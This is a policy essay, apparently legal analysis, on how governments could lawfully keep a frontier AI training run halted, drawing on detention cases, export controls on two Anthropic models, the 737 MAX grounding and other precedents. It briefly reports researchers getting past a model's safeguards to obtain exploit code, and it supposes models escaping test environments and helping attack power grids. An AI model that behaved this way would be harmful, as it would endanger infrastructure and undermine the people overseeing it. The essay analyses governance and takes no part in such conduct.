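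The government then defended its scheme before the European court in Strasbourg, which agreed with the British judges in 2009 that the emergency was real but the detention disproportionate. The detainees had argued that an emergency must be temporary. The Strasbourg court answered that its case law had never explicitly required this, and that the emergency in Northern Ireland had lasted many years. It said a government need not "wait for disaster to strike" before acting. It also gave weight to Parliament's annual reviews, and noted that the length of an emergency could affect whether the response was proportionate. The court's factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022), which doesn't bind its judges, describes the right to suspend parts of the Convention as temporary.

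The Strasbourg judges usually give governments wide discretion over emergencies, because national authorities are closer to the facts. They explained that this discretion applies to how an international court treats a country, and that national judges must still decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate. A British government could therefore expect deference when it claims that a dangerous model is an emergency, but less when it claims that only a total halt would be enough.

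Companies would probably get less protection than the detainees did, because the detainees had lost their liberty, whereas a training halt mainly affects property and business. Governments can restrict the use of property in the general interest without suspending the Convention, so the government would not have to show a threat to the life of the nation, but it would still have to meet the conditions in the 2004 Act.

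The case also gives only limited support to the argument that a danger lasts as long as its cause does. Al-Qaeda had killed thousands of people in the United States and its members were still trying to kill more, so new evidence of the danger kept appearing, such as the suicide bombings that killed 52 people in London in July 2005. A halted model can't produce evidence of that kind. On its own, the argument would also justify stopping frontier training for as long as anyone had enough chips to do it, and a judge would want to know what could end the halt.

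### What the government would need to prove

The Strasbourg judges assessed the emergency mainly on what the government knew when it suspended the right to liberty, though they could also consider later events. One alarming test result could therefore justify the first training halt. A renewal on day 700 would need evidence from around that day, and a government that submitted only its original warning would probably lose.

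Incident reports could supply some of the evidence that the emergency still exists. Developers would still be running older models for the public, and companies in other countries might still be training new ones. If these models escaped from test environments or helped criminals attack power companies, the government could argue that a more capable model would do more harm. A list of incidents would be most persuasive if it covered every serious case, including those in which safeguards had worked, because the company's lawyers would look for anything officials had left out.

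Officials should also keep testing the saved copy of the half-trained model, because it may succeed on day 700 at a task it failed on day 1 as testers find better prompts and build better software tools around it. They could run it against a replica of the grid's control systems every few months, with and without the latest defences. A rising success rate would show that the danger was growing without further training, while a falling one would suggest that the defences were working and the halt could soon end.

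Finally, the government needs to say in advance what would end the halt. For example, it could promise to lift the order once two outside teams, working three months apart, had each failed to use the model to shut down the replica grid. Such a test would answer the objection that the halt might last forever, and give the company a reason to help with the testing. The CDC's last eviction ban similarly stopped applying to a county once infections there fell far enough. But if the model passes the test, officials have to let the run resume even if they have since thought of other dangers, and if no model could pass, judges may conclude that the halt is a permanent ban.

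(A half-trained model may also pass a test that the finished model would fail. The government would need forecasts of what the rest of the training would add, and those are easier to dispute than a test result.)

Some of this evidence would be secret. In the detention cases, a special court examined secret intelligence with the help of special advocates. These lawyers had security clearance and argued for the detainees, but could not discuss the secret material with them. When the government defended the continuing emergency in December 2004, it relied on that court's findings, along with regular threat assessments and advice from the Security Service. A court could also use special advocates in a case about a training halt, but the advocates would need an expert who understood the tests and did not work for a competitor.

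### How compensation claims grow

A company under a training halt keeps its chips and its saved copy, so the government has not taken any of its property. To get compensation, the company would probably rely on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under that right, a government must normally pay for property it takes, but often doesn't have to pay when it only restricts how owners use their property.

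A restriction can become unlawful if it lasts too long. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the city of Stockholm had kept two central properties under threat of compulsory purchase, one for 23 years and the other for eight. The owners could neither get the periods shortened nor claim compensation, and the Strasbourg court ruled that they had carried an excessive burden. A two-year halt is much shorter, but two years is a long time for AI companies, whose chips and models quickly become outdated.

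The company's losses would grow unevenly. Suppose that the chips for the halted run cost £1 million a day, and that after a month the company finds other work for 80% of them. The idle chips would cost £30 million by day 30, £42 million by day 90 and £164 million by day 700. Suppose also that the finished model would have gone on sale on day 90 and earned £2 million a day in profit. By day 700 the lost profits would be £1.22 billion, more than seven times the cost of the idle chips. A court might refuse to award much of the lost profit, because nobody can be sure how well an unfinished model would have sold.

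The Strasbourg court awarded the detainees much less than it normally would, partly because the government had acted in good faith after 11 September, according to ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009). The awards ranged from €1,700 to €3,900 and still rose by about €100 for each month in detention. A government's honest mistake about AI might also reduce a company's compensation, but the mistake would be harder to call honest after 23 renewals.

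American claims could be larger. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let landlords sue for compensation over the eviction ban, on the theory that the government had taken their property by making them house tenants who did not pay. An AI company that owned its data centres might try a similar argument, although a training halt would not force it to let anyone occupy its buildings.

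A government planning a long halt could limit its bill by offering compensation early, perhaps for idle chips but not for lost profits. German courts required some compensation for companies affected by the country's nuclear phase-out. An early offer would also help the government show that the halt was proportionate, since companies would no longer bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else.

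## Existing powers that can halt an activity with no fixed expiry date

A government that doubts it can win twenty-four parliamentary votes in a row could look for a power that does not expire, and ordinary regulation has many. An aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and a factory inspector can shut down a machine, until someone has dealt with the danger. If one of these powers could stop frontier training, a long halt would not need a new AI law.

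### The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

The closest precedent in AI is the American export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending their own systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

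On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company "until further notice" to get a licence before sending either of two AI models abroad or giving any foreign person access to them. In it, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger.

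The ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about why this had happened. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company had refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official also blamed the company's reaction to the warning (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic said that the technique had found only minor vulnerabilities. It later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own, and all of them could produce the same attack code.

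The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and access resumed the next day.

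By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

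### No end date and no vote

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the permanent law that ended 17 years of emergency renewals. The act set up a process for controlling new technologies essential to national security, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018). Under the U.S. Code, the commerce secretary can impose "interim controls" on such a technology by informing a company that it needs a licence. The law does not limit how long an interim control can last. Congressional committees receive a report at least every 180 days, but nobody has to vote.

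The other power comes from a regulation meant to keep American technology away from the military intelligence agencies of certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, can tell a company that it needs a licence because the risk of these agencies using its technology is unacceptable. This requirement has no expiry date either, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal.

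The department could also act without consulting anyone outside it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court, as U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows.

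American law is stricter about some other emergency orders. Under the U.S. Code, a federal railway safety order lapses if someone challenges it and the review takes more than 30 days, unless the transport secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. No similar limit applied to Anthropic, so the controls could in theory have lasted for years.

The ban had no expiry date, but it lasted only 18 days. A halt without an expiry date can continue only if somebody still wants it to. Anthropic had reason to want the ban lifted, because it had just filed to sell shares to the public and hundreds of millions of people had lost access to a product. The government also had a reason to hurry, because, as Rozenshtein pointed out, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Lutnick could end the ban the same way he had started it, by writing a letter. A training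 halt would annoy fewer users, because the model would not yet be on sale, but the company would press just as hard to end it.

### Was the order lawful?

The main doubt was whether a company exports a model when a foreigner uses it over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that users send a question and receive an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

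The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the export rules do not treat giving the running version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

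The order was also much wider than the reason for it. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off Canadian civilians. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's hacking ability posed a real intelligence risk, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on this basis unprecedented. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

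Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. The 2018 Act says officials should identify the technologies to control through a process that includes public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four members asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process, what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the controls and who would decide. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority was at least plausible, but calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to write a proper framework.

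No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model was informational material, which Congress has largely exempted from trade restrictions. It dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A two-year training halt would last long enough for judges to rule on it.

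### Why this power does not stop training

The June order stopped people from using two finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A developer that trains a model in an American data centre with American staff exports nothing, so the company could lawfully have started a larger run that weekend. It trained the new classifier while the controls were in force.

Export controls could still apply to part of a training run. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, customers probably don't receive any technology, but employees who work directly with the weights probably do. An order barring foreign researchers from the weights of a half-trained model would therefore have a stronger legal basis than most of the June order.

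Such a control would slow the training run rather than stop it, because citizens and permanent residents could keep working on it. Rozenshtein warns that the control could also shut out the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, drive foreign talent away from American companies.

The threat of another letter may restrain companies more than the letter itself did. In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not the process the company thought best, according to Aktan's *US lifts export controls on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* (2026). The White House had only just created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, and had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.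 Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" it could use if they ignored that system.

A government might get a company to delay a training run in the same way, by hinting that it would block the finished model. This would work best on a company that needed to sell the model soon, and badly on one that mainly wanted it for its own research, since that company could use the model internally without any foreign customers.

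### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States has stopped dangerous activities for much longer under laws written for particular industries. Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after China and the European Union had done so.

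Under the U.S. Code, the FAA can issue orders immediately, with or without notice, if it believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action. Its 2019 grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, set no expiry date. The order would apply until the FAA rescinded or changed it, which the agency would do once the ban was no longer needed to address the emergency. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their certificates. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

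The FAA issued the order on thin evidence, before it knew what was wrong. Satellite data and wreckage showed some similarities between the two flights, and the FAA said only that these justified investigating a possible shared cause. The order allowed test flights without passengers, so engineers could look for the fault and try out repairs while the fleet stayed grounded. A training halt could make a similar exception for small experimental runs.

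The grounding lasted 616 days. A ban of that length under British emergency regulations would have needed 21 successive sets. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how the agency gradually turned its vague condition for ending the ban into a detailed test. The FAA worked with Boeing, airlines and foreign regulators to identify seven safety issues. Boeing redesigned the flight-control software so that it used two computers at once. Pilots from four airlines tried the changes in December 2019, and the FAA test-flew the aircraft in the week of 29 June 2020. A panel that included experts from NASA and the US Air Force, none of whom had helped to certify the original aircraft, reviewed Boeing's fixes. In September the head of the FAA flew the aircraft himself for two hours.

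The agency rescinded the order on 18 November 2020, but this did not immediately return every aircraft to service. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that a permanent airworthiness directive replaced the order for existing American aircraft. Airlines had to make the required changes before flying them again, and to train their pilots. The emergency order covered those aircraft until the directive took legal effect, so there was no gap in which airlines could fly unrepaired ones. FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) also makes a return to service depend on meeting these requirements.

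So the FAA's order was a stopgap until an ordinary rule could replace it, and the agency could make that rule itself without Congress passing anything. A British minister halting a training run has no such rule to switch to.

### The drilling moratorium of 2010

The deepwater drilling moratorium faced problems much sooner. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers and started an oil spill that lasted for months. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended new drilling in more than 500 feet of water for six months, and companies had to stop work on thirty-three wells they were already drilling. He acted under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, whose regulations let officials suspend drilling that threatens serious harm to people or the environment.

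Hornbeck, which ran supply boats for the rigs, sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. He did not think an accident on one rig justified stopping all the others, and the government had not explained why it chose 500 feet. Its safety report also implied that outside engineers had approved the six-month halt, when several of them publicly said they had not. An AI halt could meet the same objections if the government stopped every large training run because of one model, or could not explain its computing threshold. The company that sues might well be a supplier, such as a data centre owner, rather than an AI developer.

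On 8 July, an appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to start drilling again during the appeal. To resume drilling, oil companies needed rigs, crews and some confidence that the government wouldn't soon stop them again. An AI company with a saved copy of its model and idle chips could restart training within hours, so a court order blocking a training halt for even a few weeks would do much more damage.

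On 12 July, Salazar replaced the moratorium with a new one that was to run until 30 November. It dropped the depth limit and instead covered rigs with certain kinds of blowout preventer, the equipment that should have sealed the well. He also gave more reasons, including doubts about whether the industry could contain a second spill while still dealing with the first. He lifted this moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, after his department wrote new safety rules.

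Drilling did not resume straight away. Companies needed a permit for each well, and officials did not approve the first one for the kind of deepwater drilling covered by the moratorium until 28 February 2011, after companies had shown they could contain a blowout. In practice, the halt lasted nine months, longer than the six months that Feldman had blocked. He limited the permit delays too, ordering the department earlier that February to decide several overdue applications within 30 days.

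### The European Union's hold on Russian assets

The European Union has gone further in using an emergency power for a measure with no end date. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU countries froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. Most of it was at Euroclear, a financial depository in Brussels. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all member states had to renew every six months. Any one of them could have released the money by refusing to renew, and Hungary was the most likely to do so.

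On 12 December 2025 the Council, which represents the member governments, used Article 122 of the EU's main treaty instead to ban the return of the money. This article allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when there are severe problems with the supply of products such as energy. Such measures need a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, and the European Parliament has no vote. The Commission had proposed the regulation only nine days earlier.

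The regulation's ban lasts, without six-monthly renewal, until Russia has stopped the war and compensated Ukraine, and its actions no longer threaten serious harm to the EU's economy. The Council calls the ban temporary, but these conditions could take decades to meet.

Hungary and Slovakia voted against. They mainly objected that sanctions belong to foreign policy, where every country has a veto, and that the Council had relabelled a sanction as an economic measure to get around the veto. This is a serious argument, since the vote changed neither the money frozen nor the purpose of the freeze. Supporters replied, correctly, that giving Russia €210 billion to continue the war would hurt Europe's economy. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta voted in favour but insisted that the decision did not settle whether the EU could later use the money for loans to Ukraine.

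Earlier in 2025, the European Parliament had taken the Council to court for using Article 122 to set up €150 billion in defence loans without a parliamentary vote. Courts become more likely to limit an emergency article as governments use it more often to avoid a veto or a vote.

### Why some halts held and others did not

These cases suggest that a long halt doesn't always require a new law. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months under an existing law, and the EU set up an open-ended freeze without new treaty powers.

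| Halt | Expiry date | Licences already required? | What would end it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | None | Not for these models | Nothing stated in advance | Two models |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | None | Yes, for aircraft and airlines | The emergency is over, later a detailed test | One series of aircraft |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Six months | Yes, for each well | The date, or new safety rules | Almost all new deepwater wells |
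| Russian assets, 2025 | None | No | Three conditions about Russia | One central bank's money |

A licensing system helped the most, because an unlicensed oil well stays closed if officials do nothing, whereas British emergency regulations lapse unless somebody renews them. Aviation and drilling also already had inspectors, technical standards and companies used to answering inspectors' questions, so the government could start work on the day of the halt. Licences don't guarantee that the first order will survive in court, as Salazar found, but they gave him a second way to keep most of the rigs idle.

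The EU could immobilise Russian assets without using licences because the assets were easy to hold. Money in a depository stays there unless someone moves it, and Euroclear, the depository, did not want to break the law for Russia. Frontier training shares some of this advantage because it happens in a few very large data centres, but a halted AI company would keep looking for lawful ways to continue.

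The longer a halt lasts, the more important it is to have a clear test for when the activity can restart. The FAA had almost no such test at first, but it could judge Boeing's repairs against decades of rules about how an aircraft should behave. No comparable rules exist for a partly trained model. In June 2026, Anthropic was able to satisfy the government by blocking one technique, even though other models could do the same things. The case therefore gives little idea of what a government would require before letting a dangerous training run continue.

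Judge Feldman objected that the drilling moratorium covered too many rigs, but the Anthropic order shows that covering too few targets can also look unfair. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and the Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The 737 MAX order was easier to defend because it covered every aircraft with nearly the same design, whichever airline flew it. A training halt could likewise cover every run above a given capability, if officials could reliably measure that capability before the run finished.

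### What could stop frontier training now

The United States has no licence for frontier training and no published test for stopping or resuming it. It can, however, choose a narrow target by writing to a single company.

The clearest open-ended US restriction on training applies to foreign companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced American chips going to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The stated aim is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. The rule has no expiry date. It took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day BIS began asking for public comments. The United States can therefore hinder a Chinese company's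 training run in a Malaysian data centre for years, but it has no comparable power over an American company's run in Texas.

The EU's rules for powerful models apply mainly to putting them on the market. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the AI Act's computing threshold, so officials may learn of a training run before it finishes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make companies restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous model off the European market for as long as the danger lasted, but the company could continue training it.

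The EU might be able to halt frontier AI training under Article 122. If a half-trained model could soon help people attack the electricity grid, a halt would arguably fit the article's wording on energy supply better than the freeze on Russian money does. The Council could act within days, without a vote in the European Parliament, and tie the end of the halt to a safety test. Nobody has used the article this way, and any company affected would sue. The halt would also cover very little frontier training, because most of it happens in the United States and China.

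Britain has neither a licence for training nor an equivalent of Article 122. It has open-ended powers in other industries, but they don't cover AI developers. For example, ministers can order telecoms companies to stop using a particular supplier's equipment on national security grounds, as they did with Huawei in 2022, and Parliament doesn't have to approve the order.

The nearest general power is in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which lets an inspector issue a notice forbidding an activity that risks serious personal injury until the company has dealt with the risk. The notice can take effect at once, and an appeal doesn't suspend it unless a tribunal orders that. The Act protects the public as well as employees. But inspectors use these notices for dangers such as unguarded machines and unsafe scaffolding, and a training run injures nobody while it is happening. A tribunal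 would probably decide that harm caused months later by someone else using the finished model was too remote.

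## Passing a replacement law before emergency measures lapse

Britain has no existing legal power to halt training for long, so its government would probably need a new Act. Emergency regulations could keep the training run stopped while officials drafted the Act and Parliament passed it.

### From emergency regulations to an Act

Work on the Bill would have to begin on 1 March, the day the minister stops the run. Officials decide what the law should do, and specialist government lawyers draft the clauses. A minister then introduces the Bill in one House, usually the Commons. Each House debates its purpose (second reading), examines the details (committee and report stages) and approves a final text (third reading). If the second House makes changes, the Bill goes back and forth until both agree on the wording. The monarch's formal approval, Royal Assent, makes it law. Until then, the minister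 has to renew the emergency regulations every 30 days.

Many Acts take effect months after Royal Assent, on a date ministers choose later. Parliament could therefore pass an AI law in time and still leave a gap between the end of the emergency measures and the start of the new law. The *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, an emergency law to keep a steelworks open, took effect on the day it passed.

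The new Act also has to continue the duties that the regulations created. The simplest way is a clause that treats the order stopping the run as if officials had made it under the Act. Without that clause, a new regulator might have to investigate the company and issue its own order, and the company could train its model in the meantime. Other clauses would let the regulator keep the test results inspectors had copied and require the company to keep preserving its records.

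The minister revokes the regulations last, once the Act is in force. The regulations and the Act can overlap for a few days but not much longer, because with the Act in force the government can no longer say that existing law is inadequate. Under the Act, the halt no longer depends on a monthly vote or a continuing emergency, though judges can still overturn a regulator's decisions.

### Where a bridge can fail

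Officials might need months to write a licensing law, and Parliament is away for several weeks each summer, so the emergency measures may lapse before a replacement passes. The government can renew the measures to cover the delay, but each renewal gives opponents another chance to end the halt.

It may also lack the votes. The House of Lords can delay most Bills from the Commons for about a year. Whenever the regulations came up for renewal during that year, the Lords could end the halt by rejecting them, even if the Commons supported them.

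Even a one-day gap between the regulations lapsing and the Act taking effect could do lasting damage. The company could lawfully send its saved copy to a data centre abroad, where a British regulator would struggle to control it. Parliament could later forbid the company to use anything it had trained during the gap, but human rights law would bar punishment for training that was lawful at the time.

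Finally, Parliament may pass a law that does less than the regulations did. The House of Lords Constitution Committee noted that the Coronavirus Act 2020 contained no specific power to lock down England. Ministers could use the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 instead, but no older Act would let them halt AI training if a new AI law left out that power. A government short of votes might accept inspections in place of a halt. That weaker law would also make new emergency regulations harder to defend in court.

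### How fast parliaments have legislated

The table shows how long several laws took and how many successive sets of 30-day regulations a British government would have needed to cover that time.

| Law | From the event to the law | From the Bill's introduction | Sets of regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | 16 days | Same day | 1 |
| US, Patriot Act 2001 | 45 days | 3 days | 2 |
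| UK, Coronavirus Act 2020 | 54 days | 6 days | 2 |
| UK, Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 | 94 days | 32 days | 4 |
| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No single event | 388 days by 5 December 2026, and not yet law | At least 13 |

(The events are the steelworks' announcement that it might close its furnaces, the attacks of 11 September 2001 for both terrorism laws, and the first confirmed British cases of Covid-19. The last row counts only from the Bill's introduction.)

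For a training halt, the time from the event to the law's passage is a better guide than the time from the bill's introduction, because drafting takes time too. The Patriot Act's three days are especially misleading because members of Congress had been working on earlier versions for weeks and put the final text into a new bill shortly before voting on it.

Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* is closest in size to a full AI law, with well over a hundred sections on subjects from terrorist funds to laboratory security. It passed all its Commons stages between 12 and 26 November, but the Lords fought over it until mid-December. More time would have given critics a better chance to expose the flaws in its power to detain foreign suspects, a power over which the government lost in court three years later.

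Delay matters because the emergency regulations have to stay in force until the Act is ready. If each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, the chance that every renewal passes is 86% with four sets of regulations but only 54% with 13.

### The British cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill gives an idea of how quickly Parliament moves when ministers do not treat a law as an emergency. It would widen the rules that make companies protect important computer systems and report attacks on them. The bill has been in development for more than five years, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026).

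The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 12 November 2025. According to UK Parliament, MPs held the second reading in January 2026 and finished the committee stage in February, but did not complete the Bill until 16 June. Parliament began a new session between the committee stage and that date. Bills normally die when a session ends, but MPs agreed to carry this one over. The Lords held their second reading in July and started examining the Bill in detail in September.

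In October the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was working and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. The Bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, and MPs rejected one of the Lords' changes, Amendment 108, by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If they insist on their version, the Bill will go back to the Commons.

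With a majority of 162, the government probably had plenty of votes. The Bill took more than a year because ministers gave other Bills priority and the subject is complicated. They would move faster to replace an emergency order, but an AI law would be at least as complicated.

The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October, eleven months after introducing the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that consultation with industry and secondary legislation will follow, so passing the Bill will not immediately settle what AI companies have to do. A training halt that depended on powers of this kind would have to wait for that legislation as well as for Royal Assent.

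### Why some bills pass in days

Parliament passes urgent Bills quickly when they do something simple. The appendix to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* lists dozens of them from 1974 onwards, most of which MPs dealt with in one day. One postponed local elections because of foot-and-mouth disease, and another raised the state steel company's borrowing limit. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lords Constitution Committee warns EU withdrawal bill should not set fast-tracking precedent*, the same committee said in 2017 that it was less worried than usual about fast-tracking the Bill to begin Britain's departure from the European Union, because the Bill was short and simple.

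The 2025 steel law is the extreme case. British Steel's Chinese owner planned to close the company's two blast furnaces in Scunthorpe, and blast furnaces are very hard to restart once cold. Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April and published the Bill less than two hours before the debate. Both Houses passed it unopposed that day, according to LBC's *Parliament approves emergency powers to take control of Scunthorpe steelworks* (2025).

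The steel law has ten sections. It lets a minister order a steelmaker in England to keep using particular equipment, and take control of the equipment if the company disobeys. Executives who ignore an order can go to prison for up to two years, compared with three months under the 2004 Act. The law also lets the government pay compensation. It has no expiry date. Ghazi, in *Anything but Ironclad*, writes that peers proposed several safeguards, including a sunset clause, but did not vote on them after a minister promised to update Parliament every four sitting weeks. The Act itself did not require these updates.

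A government that needs to act quickly could model an AI law on this one. A few clauses could ban training above a stated threshold, bring the ban into force at once and set a penalty. The ban should apply to any developer, as the steel law applies to any steelmaker, because a company singled out by a Bill may have a right to petition against it.

A licensing system would be much harder to write in a weekend, so two Acts might work better than one. Britain has done this twice with companies in trouble. In February 2008, Parliament took a few days to pass a law that let ministers nationalise failing banks, starting with Northern Rock. The power to take over more banks lasted only a year. Parliament passed a permanent system for failing banks in February 2009, and the main powers took effect on the day the temporary ones ran out.

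The second steel Act took longer because the first had no deadline. Ministers introduced a nationalisation Bill on 14 May 2026, 13 months after the emergency sitting. In June, MPs considered the repeal of the 2025 Act, among other subjects (Valerie Vaz MP, *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). The Bill became law on 15 July, and British Steel entered public ownership the next day (Railway Pro, *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*, 2026). The longer wait was useful for keeping furnaces alight, but if a short AI law had no expiry date, ministers might have little reason to finish its replacement. The banking law's one-year limit gave them a reason and allowed far more time than a 30-day regulation does.

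Laws passed quickly also tend to start from earlier drafts. British officials had prepared a Bill for an influenza pandemic before Covid-19 appeared, and adapted it into the Coronavirus Bill. The US Justice Department had previously asked for some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the 20-year proposal, has written the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and restrict AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in September, according to UnHerd (2026). Ministers could work from it, but it targets superintelligence, whereas the model in the example is dangerous because it could help people attack the grid.

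Political agreement may be the hardest part of passing a replacement law. The US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to one, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. By contrast, the MPs and peers who asked for a ban on superintelligence in 2026 make up about a twentieth of Parliament, and the government turned them down. A disaster could change many minds in a day, but a minister who acts before a disaster, as the law allows, would have to find a majority without that shift in opinion.

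### Germany's nuclear moratorium

Germany's shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors in 2011 is the closest precedent for turning a temporary halt into a lasting one. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Three days later, Merkel announced that she would suspend the extension for three months, and on 15 March she agreed with the leaders of the states concerned to shut the seven oldest reactors for the same period. An eighth reactor was already out of service.

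A chancellor can't suspend an Act of parliament, so the government needed another legal basis. It chose a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets regulators temporarily stop a reactor if it breaks the rules or may be dangerous. The federal environment ministry asked the states to use this power, and on 18 March Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to keep both reactors at its Biblis plant shut for three months.

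The order was weak because nothing had changed at Biblis. The disaster in Japan justified checking German reactors again, but it was not evidence that Biblis was unsafe. RWE sued on 1 April. In February 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because officials had neither given RWE a chance to respond beforehand nor shown that the law's conditions were met. The Federal Administrative Court refused to allow an appeal that December, long after the reactors had closed for good.

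While the reactors were shut, the government prepared a law. The country's reactor safety experts examined all the plants, and a separate commission on the ethics of energy recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years. The government introduced its Bill in early June, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. It took effect on 6 August. The eight reactors immediately lost their permission to produce electricity, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

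The new law took effect 148 days after the accident, which was quick for the permanent closure of an industry. The drafters could build on a phase-out law from 2002, and most of the opposition already wanted nuclear power to end. But the three-month orders ran out in mid-June, about seven weeks before the new law took effect. The reactors stayed off during those weeks even though the orders had lapsed.

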